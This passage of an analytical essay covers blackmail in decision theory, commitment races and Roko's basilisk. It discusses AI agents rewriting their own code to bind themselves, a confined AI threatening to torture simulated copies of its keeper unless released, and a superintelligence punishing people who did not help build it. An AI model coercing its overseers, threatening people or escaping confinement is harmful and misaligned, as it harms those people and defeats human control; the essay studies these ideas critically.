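In the second case, the researcher has a copy of the investor's original code. The investor knows this and can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows it can do this, so she has to work out whether the original code would lead the investor to turn itself into a refuser.

The investor would do better if it rewrote itself to refuse, because the researcher would discover this from the original code and leave the virus alone. But a causal investor reasons that she is studying an old copy, and that nothing it does to itself now can affect what the copy does. If the copy would make itself refuse, there will be no virus and no need to change. If the copy would not, the virus will come, and an investor that had made itself refuse would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Rewriting itself seems to bring no benefit and might lose it another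 $50 million, so the investor stays as it is. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the copy, releases the virus and collects her money.

Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal investor might pay $49 million to stop someone from turning it into an agent that refuses to pay. A chance to change before the researcher has seen its original code would not help, because the investor would still regard the choice made by the researcher's copy as separate from its own. More generally, a causal agent will rewrite itself to handle prediction problems that begin after the rewrite, but not those that began earlier. Even an agent that follows the updateless version of causal decision theory pays in Retro Blackmail.

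An investor that follows functional decision theory treats its own decision and the copy's as the same decision. It decides to refuse and expects the copy to refuse too. This is reasonable when the researcher has the investor's complete code. If she had only read some of the investor's old emails, her prediction might have little to do with how the investor decides now, and refusing would be much riskier.

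### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks readers to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, on the grounds that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent that.

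He assumes the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a determined refuser may receive a demand. He also assumes the victim will certainly never face a similar demand again, so refusing does nothing for the victim's reputation.

Schwarz also questions the claim that refusers do better. Among people who have received a demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes people who never received one. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should include them. But he denies that this determines what the agent should do once a demand has arrived, much as Parfit denied that a good reason to become irrational makes the later acts rational.

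Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar case. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. Suppose she always threatens people who would pay and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. Paying then loses $1,000 on average and refusing loses $900. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing even for a victim who is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If she threatened more than 0.1% of refusers, they would recommend paying. (They give 0.011% as an example of an error rate at which the victim should pay, but this is probably a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average.)

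The same calculation makes Schwarz's example less damaging to functional decision theory than it sounds. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, the theory recommends refusing to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. No human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate, so in any realistic version the theory recommends paying, as Schwarz does. But the objection still applies to the victim holding the letter, who gives up $1 million to save $1,000.

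Soares and Fallenstein suggest thinking of the refusing investor as unable to tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction, in which case its refusal could still prevent the threat. A LessWrong reader gave a similar answer to Schwarz, who replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. That seems right for a person reading a letter, but it is less obvious for a program, which someone could be running as a test.

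Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a policy by how it does on average for everyone who might be threatened, while Schwarz thinks a choice should be judged by what it does for someone facing the threat, however that came about.

He also suggests that people can resist blackmail without functional decision theory if they have enough pride. A causal investor that hated giving in by more than the equivalent of $50 million would prefer to refuse even after the virus had been released. The researcher would see this in its code and not blackmail it. Pride would also work in Retro Blackmail if it was in the original code. It helps the target in the same way that a taste for revenge helps the punisher. It also has a similar drawback, because a proud target will refuse even when refusing offers no protection.

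### Threats against many people

Refusing protects Alice only if Bob would treat her differently because of it. Suppose instead that he can build a machine that punishes everyone who has not paid him, with no exceptions. Each person who pays is worth 50 to him, and each punishment costs him 1. If a share *x* of the targets pay, the machine is worth building when

50*x* > 1 − *x*,

which is true when *x* is more than 1 in 51, or just under 2%. With 1,000 targets, he gains 20 if 20 of them pay and loses 31 if only 19 do.

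If exactly 20 people pay, the other 980 each lose 100, even though nearly everyone has refused. One more refusal would make the machine unprofitable, but only because the number of payers happens to be exactly 20. If 50 people pay and one of them switches to refusing, Bob's gain falls from 1,550 to 1,499. He still builds the machine, and the person who switched loses 100 instead of 50.

Bob would rather not threaten the refusers, since punishing them brings him nothing. With 20 payers, checking everyone in advance would save him 980, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 0.98 per person. Cheap and accurate prediction can therefore help people who refuse. If checking costs more, Bob does best by threatening everyone.

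Refusing can also work if enough people do it together. Suppose 40 of the 50 payers make decisions in the same way, so they will all pay or all refuse. If they refuse, only 10 payers remain, Bob drops the plan, and each of the 40 saves 50. If only 20 of the 50 are linked, their refusal leaves 30 payers, enough for Bob to go ahead, and the 20 would have done better to pay. An enforceable ban on paying blackmailers could also link people's decisions, even if they don't think alike.

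The threshold depends on what punishment costs. If each punishment cost Bob 25, he would need a third of the targets to pay. If he made a profit on each punishment, he would need none of them to pay, so refusal could not stop him.

### The race to commit first

Alice wants Bob to learn, before he decides whether to be a punisher, that she will refuse. Bob wants her to learn, before she decides whether to refuse, that he will punish. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes this contest in *The Commitment Races problem* and compares it to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

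| Who commits | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob commits to punishing, and Alice finds out before deciding | −50 | +50 |
| Alice commits to refusing, and Bob finds out before deciding | 0 | 0 |
| Both commit without knowing about the other | −100 | −1 |

If Bob has to decide without knowing what Alice has done, committing to punish is worthwhile for him unless the chance that she has committed to refuse is above 50/51, or about 98%. The threshold is so high because he loses very little if they both commit. If Alice stays flexible, she loses 50, because even if Bob has not yet committed, he will see that she gives in to threats and then commit. If she commits to refusing, she loses 100 if Bob has already committed and nothing otherwise. She should therefore commit only if the chance that Bob has already committed is below one half.

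Kokotajlo explains that an agent comes second in this race if it learns about the other's commitment and then adapts to it, regardless of which agent acts earlier. Bob can therefore win even though he will not run for another thirty years, if Alice reads his code before she settles her own policy. She might do better to decide before reading it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed something like this, with each side committing before it simulates the other. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. There is still a more modest hope that small conflicts between the two sides' commitments need not end in disaster.

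Agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they bind themselves, but each gains an advantage by binding itself early, so they may make commitments they have not thought through. Kokotajlo worries mostly about artificial agents, which could bind themselves by changing their code, while people find this harder. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but could not commit herself to doing it.

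Two agents can end up fighting even if they only want to protect themselves from bullies. Kokotajlo imagines that each commits to punishing unreasonable demands, but that they use different standards of what is reasonable. For example, suppose two farms have to divide 100 hectares, and the smaller farm can use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each farm 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each farm the same fraction of the most it could have obtained, so the large farm gets about 67 and the small one about 33. If each farm has sworn to fight for its share under the standard it prefers, they will fight, because the large farm demands about 67 hectares and the small one 50, which is more than the 100 available.

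They could limit the damage by resisting unfair demands only some of the time. If the large farm demands 67 hectares, the small one could agree slightly less than 75% of the time. The large farm would then average a little less than 50 hectares, so it would have done better to ask for 50. The farms would fight about a quarter of the time instead of every time. Alice could use the same method on Bob and pay him slightly less than once in 51 times, so that he would still lose money by threatening her. But this method works only if the opponent responds to incentives, and one that had already committed to a demand would make it anyway.

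Updateless agents can avoid the crudest mistakes, because their policies can include a response to each situation they might face. But DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that they still have a reason to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. Each wants the other to adapt, so they can still make incompatible demands. He nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

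### Why refusal fails against a court

A burglar cannot escape prison by proving that the threat of prison never influenced him. The court punishes offenders even when it did not expect them to comply, because it wants to deter other people. It may also want to prevent the burglar from committing more crimes or give him what he deserves. In this respect the court is like Bob's machine, except that most people comply with the law and one person's refusal makes almost no difference.

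A court that spared everyone it expected to offend would also give people a reason to become impossible to deter. Bentham thought it pointless to punish young children and the insane, because the threat of punishment cannot influence them. The law can spare them fairly safely, since adults can't become children to escape a penalty, but it can't safely spare people who have decided to ignore the law.

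This explanation applies whether or not the court's demands are fair. Refusing works no better against a gang that burns down every shop whose owner won't pay for protection. Someone who wants to resist extortion but obey fair laws therefore needs another way to distinguish the two.

One common test is to consider what the punisher would do if punishing could not influence anybody. The researcher would never release her virus if it could not bring her any money, so her threat is extortion. A company that tells its supplier it will leave unless the price falls by 5% is making a threat if it would rather stay and is only hoping for a discount. But if it has found a cheaper supplier and would leave anyway, it is giving a warning, and the supplier is better off for hearing it.

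The test gives the wrong answer for a court that punishes only to deter. The town council would not spend 60 on a hearing about a felled wood if the hearing could not influence any landowner, so the test classes its fine as extortion, however reasonable the law. A blackmailer who would enjoy the crash passes the test, because she would release the virus even if doing so influenced no one. A punisher could even learn to enjoy punishing in order to pass. The test also counts Alice's own policy as a threat, since refusing a Bob who is sure to punish her hurts them both and makes sense only as a way to influence him.

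Another test compares the target's position with what it would have been if the punisher had never existed. The investor would be better off without the researcher, but the landowner would also be better off without the council, and could fell the wood and keep the 100. The council is merely protecting something only if the town had a claim on the wood. If the landowner had every right to fell it, the fine looks like extortion again. The test therefore requires first deciding who is entitled to what, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

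With retroactive punishment, it can be especially hard to agree on that answer, because the punisher may announce its claim only after the act. For example, New York and its opponents disagreed about whether its charge on oil companies was compensation or a punishment for lawful conduct. If the opponents were right, the charge resembles extortion, but refusing to give in to threats would still not have protected the companies, because the state wanted the money and would have billed even a company that it knew would never have pumped less oil to avoid the charge.

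## Roko's basilisk: a punisher whose existence depends on the target

Roko's basilisk is a hypothetical AI that would punish people who knew about it and did not help build it. Unlike the state of New York, which would have existed whatever the oil companies did, the basilisk would exist only if people built it. A LessWrong user called Roko posted the thought experiment in July 2010. The name refers to a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would put a person in danger if the argument were right.

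### What Roko argued

Roko was writing about a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, that people had designed to be benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that such a system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko's argument goes like this:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent a great deal of death and suffering, so it would want people to have created it sooner and to have made its creation more likely.
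2. It may therefore have committed itself to punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival and did not give all their spare income to reducing them.
3. People who foresee this punishment have a reason to give more.
4. People who have thought about the argument are better able to work out how the superintelligence would reason, so they are its most likely targets.

Roko accepted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought it was the sort of injustice a utilitarian would approve of. He concluded that nobody should build a system that reasons this way.

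Many retellings reverse Roko's conclusion. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) quotes *Business Insider*, which concluded that people had better help the robots. In the original discussion, a commenter called Gerard pointed out that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation behind LessWrong, rather than more donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He wanted to give the planned system a different goal, one that ruled out threatening people who were trying to reduce the risks.

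Roko's basilisk is easy to misread, because the claim that a machine would punish people who didn't help build it can be a reason either to help or to make sure that nobody builds it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* presents the argument as a reason to support or fund particular ideas about artificial intelligence. Bensinger complains that such accounts never identify anyone who used the argument to ask for money.

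Roko took the threat seriously. His post suggested a way for worried donors to escape punishment. It relied on the view that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. On that view, a donor who bought a lottery ticket and firmly intended to give away the winnings would give away a fortune in at least one branch. When someone asked whether Roko was really doing this, he answered "sure".

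### A threat that depends on its own success

The landowner's decision about the wood had no effect on whether the punisher would exist. A potential donor's decision might. Let *e* be the chance that the superintelligence comes to exist if the donor refuses to help, and *v* the chance that it would then punish the donor. If it never punishes helpers, helping is cheaper when

*c* < *S* × *e* × *v*.

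Suppose helping costs 100, the penalty is 1,000 and *v* is 50%. If the superintelligence has a 60% chance of existing without this donor, the threat is worth 300 and the donor helps. If the chance is 10%, the threat is worth 50 and the donor refuses. A donor whose help is indispensable can refuse safely, because the superintelligence will then never exist to impose the penalty.

The superintelligence would gain most from the help of people it could not exist without, but the threat has most force against people whose help makes almost no difference, since the superintelligence will probably exist whatever they do.

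Punishing helpers by mistake weakens the threat further. Suppose the superintelligence would mistakenly punish 10% of helpers, and one donor's help would raise its chance of existing from 20% to 60%. The donor has a 10% chance of being punished if they refuse and a 6% chance if they help, so the threat is worth 40. It would be worth 80 if the donor's help had no effect on whether the superintelligence existed.

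With many donors, each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose the superintelligence will exist if and only if at least 100 out of 1,000 people help. If everyone else helps, a person who refuses loses an average of 500, so paying the 100 to help is better. If nobody else helps, one person's help would achieve nothing and refusing is safe. Both outcomes are stable, but in the second nobody pays or is punished. To refuse, people need only some confidence that the others won't build the superintelligence.

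People who want a benevolent superintelligence for the good it would do can build one that doesn't punish people for the past. Yudkowsky said, in a remark that RationalWiki quotes, that if he had expected some design to torture people who had not helped, he would have built a different one.

### How much one person's help is worth

Even if one donor could hardly affect the arrival of a superintelligence, a small effect could matter a great deal to a utilitarian. More than 150,000 people die every day, and Roko's superintelligence could supposedly have saved them.

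Suppose the date of the superintelligence's creation depends only on money, and researchers spend $100 million a year. An extra $50,000 would pay for about four and a half hours of research, and bringing the date forward by that much would save around 27,000 lives. Research doesn't speed up so neatly with funding, and a donation might go to a project that fails or makes matters worse. Some ways of reducing the risk of extinction would also delay the superintelligence. Still, the possible gain is so large that the smallness of one donation isn't enough to refute the argument.

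### Whether it would gain by punishing

The most obvious objection Yudkowsky gave in 2014 was that a superintelligence that followed causal decision theory would not punish the donors once it existed. People need to create it only once, so it would have no later donors to deter. If it was also the last powerful agent, it would have no successors that might punish it for being lenient.

Roko relied instead on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to functional decision theory. Under this theory, the superintelligence could have the same reason to punish that Bob has, but only if people's expectations of it depend on its actual decision.

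Those expectations come from essays, films and people's own temperaments, all of which would be the same whether the real superintelligence turned out to be vengeful or forgiving. Roko thought that people who had considered his argument would be better at simulating the superintelligence. But they learn from the argument how an imaginary agent might reason, and they can't check whether the real one will reason that way. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

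Even if the superintelligence could predict people extremely well, the threat would give it a reason to punish only if people had predicted what it would do before anyone had written its code.

Yudkowsky objects that a blackmailer would rather have its threat believed without using resources to carry it out. This objection is particularly strong for Roko's basilisk, because bloggers and journalists have already spread the fear without the superintelligence using any resources. Once the superintelligence exists, the fear can no longer speed up its creation.

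Roko used the word "precommitted", but the superintelligence, like Bob, would come into existence too late to commit itself. Its designers would have to build in the punishment and let potential donors inspect the code. They would then be building a machine to punish their own supporters, and a designer who feared such a machine could leave the punishment out.

### Whether a benevolent agent would do it

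A defender of the argument can reply that punishing people would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources. For punishment to be worthwhile, people's expectations would then need to depend on the superintelligence's real policy, as they did for Alice and Bob, but only very slightly.

This reply works better for a cruel superintelligence than for a benevolent one, which would have to count the victims' suffering as a cost. Suppose 1,000 people understand the threat and 100 of them would help in any case. Because their forecasts barely depend on what the superintelligence will do, a genuine policy of punishment gains only one more helper. That person's help makes the superintelligence arrive a few hours earlier, which saves 27,000 lives, but it then has to punish the 899 people who refused. If each punishment is worse than about 30 deaths, the policy does more harm than good. If their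 forecasts do not depend on the policy at all, the superintelligence punishes 900 people without gaining any helpers.

A lighter penalty would cause less suffering, but Roko imagined that people would have to give away all their spare income to avoid punishment. Few would do this to escape a small chance of a mild penalty. A penalty frightening enough to persuade sceptics is therefore likely to be one a benevolent agent would hate to impose.

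Yudkowsky denied that such an agent would deserve to be called friendly or utilitarian, because torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. He put the probability that a friendly superintelligence would torture people for not helping at about zero. That seems right if its designers succeed in giving it those values. Roko worried that a system that simply added up benefits and harms might approve of a cruelty that most people would reject. The worry is reasonable, but the arithmetic above suggests that even such a system would have reason to punish only if people's expectations depended on its policy much more closely than they probably would.

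### A reward for knowing nothing

Roko's superintelligence spares people who never knew about the risks. In the passage that RationalWiki reproduces, Roko imagined a future that was pleasant for people who had ignored the problem but hellish for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. Someone who gave a tenth of their income might suffer, while a neighbour who knew nothing of the risks and gave nothing would be safe.

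This gives people a reason to avoid the subject. If helping means a loss of 100 and the punishment a loss of 300, a person who learns of the threat will help and lose 100. A person who never learns of it loses nothing, so it would be worth giving up as much as 100 to remain ignorant. Anyone who cares about their friends has a similar reason not to tell them, which limits the threat's reach because it can influence only people who have heard of it.

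Kaplow's retroactive liability had the opposite effect, because it gave the chemical firm a reason to test its waste. If the law had held firms liable only when they knew their waste was poisonous, the firm would have been better off not testing.

The superintelligence could try to fix this by punishing people who had deliberately avoided the subject, but it would then have to distinguish them from people who had been busy with other things. If it punished everyone who had not helped, the threat would still have no effect on those who had never heard of it, and the punishment would cause far more suffering.

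In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky told people not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because enough detail would give the superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. He also thought people should accept beneficial bargains with distant agents and ignore all their attempts at blackmail.

### Rival punishers

Humans might create many different superintelligences. One might punish people who had not helped it, while another might punish those who had helped its competitor. A third, built by people who hated blackmail, might punish anyone who had given in to such threats.

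Suppose there is a 3% chance of a superintelligence that would impose a penalty of 10,000 on people who refused to help. The expected penalty for refusing is 300, which is enough to make someone pay 100 to help. Now add a 2.5% chance of a rival that would impose the same penalty on people who did help. Helping then carries an expected penalty of 250, so the net incentive to help falls to 50 and the person would no longer pay 100. If the rival were more likely than the first superintelligence, the combined threats would favour refusing.

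Opposing demands need not be equally likely. People seem more likely to build a machine that favours its builders than one that punishes them, so a defender of the argument has some reason to expect most of the demands to agree. But a donor doesn't know which project will succeed, and helping one may mean hindering another. To act on the threat, the donor would have to know which superintelligence was coming and what it would demand.

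People could also make threats of their own. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a post on LessWrong, discusses Rolf Nelson's suggestion that humans could commit themselves to creating thousands of artificial intelligences that would simulate the situation and punish any machine that tortured simulated people. The post objects that this would mean creating beings in order to punish them, which resembles what the basilisk does. In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky raised the gentler idea that a friendly superintelligence could cancel out the effects of whatever people had done in response to real blackmail, so that blackmailers would have nothing to gain.

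### The simulation variant

Another version of the argument, meant to avoid the problem of punishing people for the past, is that the target may already be living in a simulation the punisher controls. RationalWiki traces this idea to a February 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, some months before Roko's, and notes that Roko didn't use it. Roko suggested that a superintelligence might punish simulated copies of people, but he didn't argue that his readers might be those copies.

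In the usual example, an artificial intelligence confined to a computer asks its keeper to release it. It threatens to run 999 exact copies of the keeper and torture every copy that refuses. The keeper cannot tell whether they are the original or a copy. If they are equally likely to be any of the 1,000, they have a 99.9% chance of being a copy, and refusing looks very dangerous.

The change matters because a simulated keeper faces a punisher that already exists, and the torture would follow the refusal, as punishment ordinarily follows an act. It also makes the threat personal. Someone might not care much if a future machine tortured a copy of them, just as the landowner might not care much about a fine on an heir. RationalWiki goes further, saying that the punishment is irrelevant to anyone who does not regard the copy as themselves. This is too strong, since people can dread a stranger's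 torture, but the threat does weaken as concern for the copy falls.

The superintelligence still has no obvious reason to run the simulation. A simulated donor can't help create the superintelligence, because the donor's money and work exist only inside the simulation. The superintelligence could benefit only if the threat of simulation had moved real people to help before it existed, and if their expectations depended on what it later did, which is the original difficulty.

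Being unsure whether one is a copy can also be a reason to refuse. It was for Soares and Fallenstein's investor, because refusing might have prevented the threat. Whether a copy should give in depends on why someone is running it, which the copy doesn't know.

The LessWrong post offers a probabilistic argument for the simulation variant. In its example, a person wonders whether to help create simulated people who will face the same question and suffer if they answer no. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers this question in an ordinary world, but nearly everyone does in a world that past believers have filled with such simulations. If people should reason as though they were randomly selected from everyone who exists, then asking the question is evidence that favours the simulation-filled world by a factor of 10,000.

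That factor has to be multiplied by the starting odds of the second world. Odds of one in a million rise to only about one in 100, while odds of one in 10,000 become roughly even. The argument provides no basis for choosing the starting odds.

Rival punishers are a more serious problem. Somebody could have filled a world with people asking the same question and decided to punish those who answered *yes*. The evidence favours that world by the same factor of 10,000, so the evidence can't help anyone decide how to answer. The post's author notices that the reasoning would support any theory in which most people had the same thoughts as oneself. In the comments, the author also doubts the first step, because each world contains only one person who is "me", however many similar people there are. Philosophers disagree about how to count in such cases.

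A commenter on the same post points out that the people most likely to fear this blackmail are the blackmailers. A superintelligence that believed the argument would worry about pleasing whoever might be simulating it, and might not spend time on people who died long ago. It would punish them only if it thought its own simulator would punish it for failing to. That simulator would need another simulator to fear, and so on until the end of the universe. If everyone knows where the chain ends, the last simulator has no one to fear and so no reason to punish, which removes the reason for each one before it.

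### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Writers often compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as if God exists, because the believer gains heaven if God exists and gives up only something finite if not. The basilisk replaces heaven with escape from a terrible punishment. But people's decisions don't affect whether Pascal's God exists, whereas a superintelligence needs people to build it. People would therefore be safe from the basilisk if enough of them rejected Roko's argument, while those who rejected Pascal's could still all go to hell.

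Infinite penalties can make it impossible to choose between actions by comparing their expected penalties. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a superintelligence that will torture refusers forever, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a rival that will do the same to helpers. If eternal torture counts as an infinite penalty, helping and refusing both have an infinite expected penalty, even though the first superintelligence is ten million times more likely.

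| | Refusers suffer forever | Helpers suffer forever | Nobody suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1% | One in a billion | Almost 99% |
| Loss from helping | 100 | Infinite | 100 |
| Loss from refusing | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

Any positive chance of an infinite loss makes the average loss infinite. Helping and refusing therefore have the same average loss, even though a refuser is ten million times as likely to suffer. The averages would still be equal if the two chances were swapped. Because multiplying by infinity removes all information about likelihood, the table provides no basis for choosing between helping and refusing.

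Leaving out the rival solves little. The table then favours helping, but it would do so whatever finite sacrifice that required and however unlikely the punishment was. A person who helps with a probability of 99.9% would also rank no better than one who always refuses, because both have an infinite average loss. A person could instead minimise the chance of infinite suffering and ignore everything else. They would then have to give away all they owned to reduce that chance by one in a billion, and do the same for the next stranger who described an infinite penalty.

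Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager with finite amounts. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it partly to avoid the difficulties with infinity. A mugger threatens someone with an astronomical penalty unless they hand over a small sum. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the penalty is so large that paying still seems better on average.

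The paper imagines a mugger who threatens an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The mugger will destroy 100 billion billion paperclips unless the AI hands over 1,000. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, its expected loss from refusing is 100 million paperclips, so it gives up the 1,000. The paper suggests that the AI might want to change its own goals so that giving in would no longer be the best choice.

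If the penalty is huge but finite, the probabilities still matter, but tiny errors in them can decide the result. Suppose the penalty is a trillion. If refusing to help is more likely to be punished than helping, by just one in a billion, then refusing carries an expected penalty 1,000 higher. If helping is more likely to be punished by the same amount, the threat becomes a reason not to help. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of unknown superintelligences that precisely, so the result will mostly depend on which possibilities the person happened to think of.

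Roko himself didn't think the danger was so improbable. In a later comment, in which he wished he had never come across these ideas, he put the probability at about one in 500. At that level, a penalty 500 times as great as the burden of helping would be enough to justify helping. The comparison with Pascal also becomes weaker, because people insure themselves against less likely disasters.

But one in 500 is hard to justify. If five independent conditions each had a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in 400. The argument needs several conditions like these, such as that people will build a superintelligence and that it will be able to identify those who refused. It also needs people's expectations in 2010 to have depended on the real superintelligence's later choice, which seems much less than 30% likely.

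### The ban and the publicity

Yudkowsky replied to the post by calling Roko an idiot, and within about four hours he deleted the post and its discussion. He banned the subject from LessWrong for around five years. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. Since reading about it could benefit no one, he thought the responsible course was to keep it off the site. He later called the deletion a huge mistake.

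The ban made the idea famous. It also prevented LessWrong's users from explaining publicly that most of them had rejected the argument, so for several years outsiders relied mainly on RationalWiki. In July 2014, David Auerbach's *Slate* article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the argument's assumptions. According to LessWrong's account, articles making such claims have cited no evidence except the moderators' behaviour.

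In 2018 the basilisk reached a wider audience through the businessman Elon Musk and the musician Grimes, who began a relationship after both had joked about it. The Conversation covered the story and presented a version of the thought experiment in which people must choose between becoming obsolete and facing eternal punishment. It did not mention that Roko had argued against building the machine. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still describes the idea as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists".

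Scholars of religion have also studied Roko's basilisk. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), treats it as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments outside any church that take a religious form. Fryderyk Kwiatkowski, in the 2026 conference paper *Punished by the Future*, describes it as a dark counterpart to Silicon Valley's utopian hopes. Both works examine what the idea means to people and leave open whether a superintelligence would have a reason to punish anyone.

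There is some evidence that the argument frightened people. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the possibility, and Yudkowsky said in his deletion notice that the post had caused psychological damage to at least some readers. Neither gave names or details. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few people there seemed to take the argument very seriously.

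The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she described coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly artificial intelligences would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. In Roko's scenario, by contrast, the superintelligence would have punished her for not trying hard enough.
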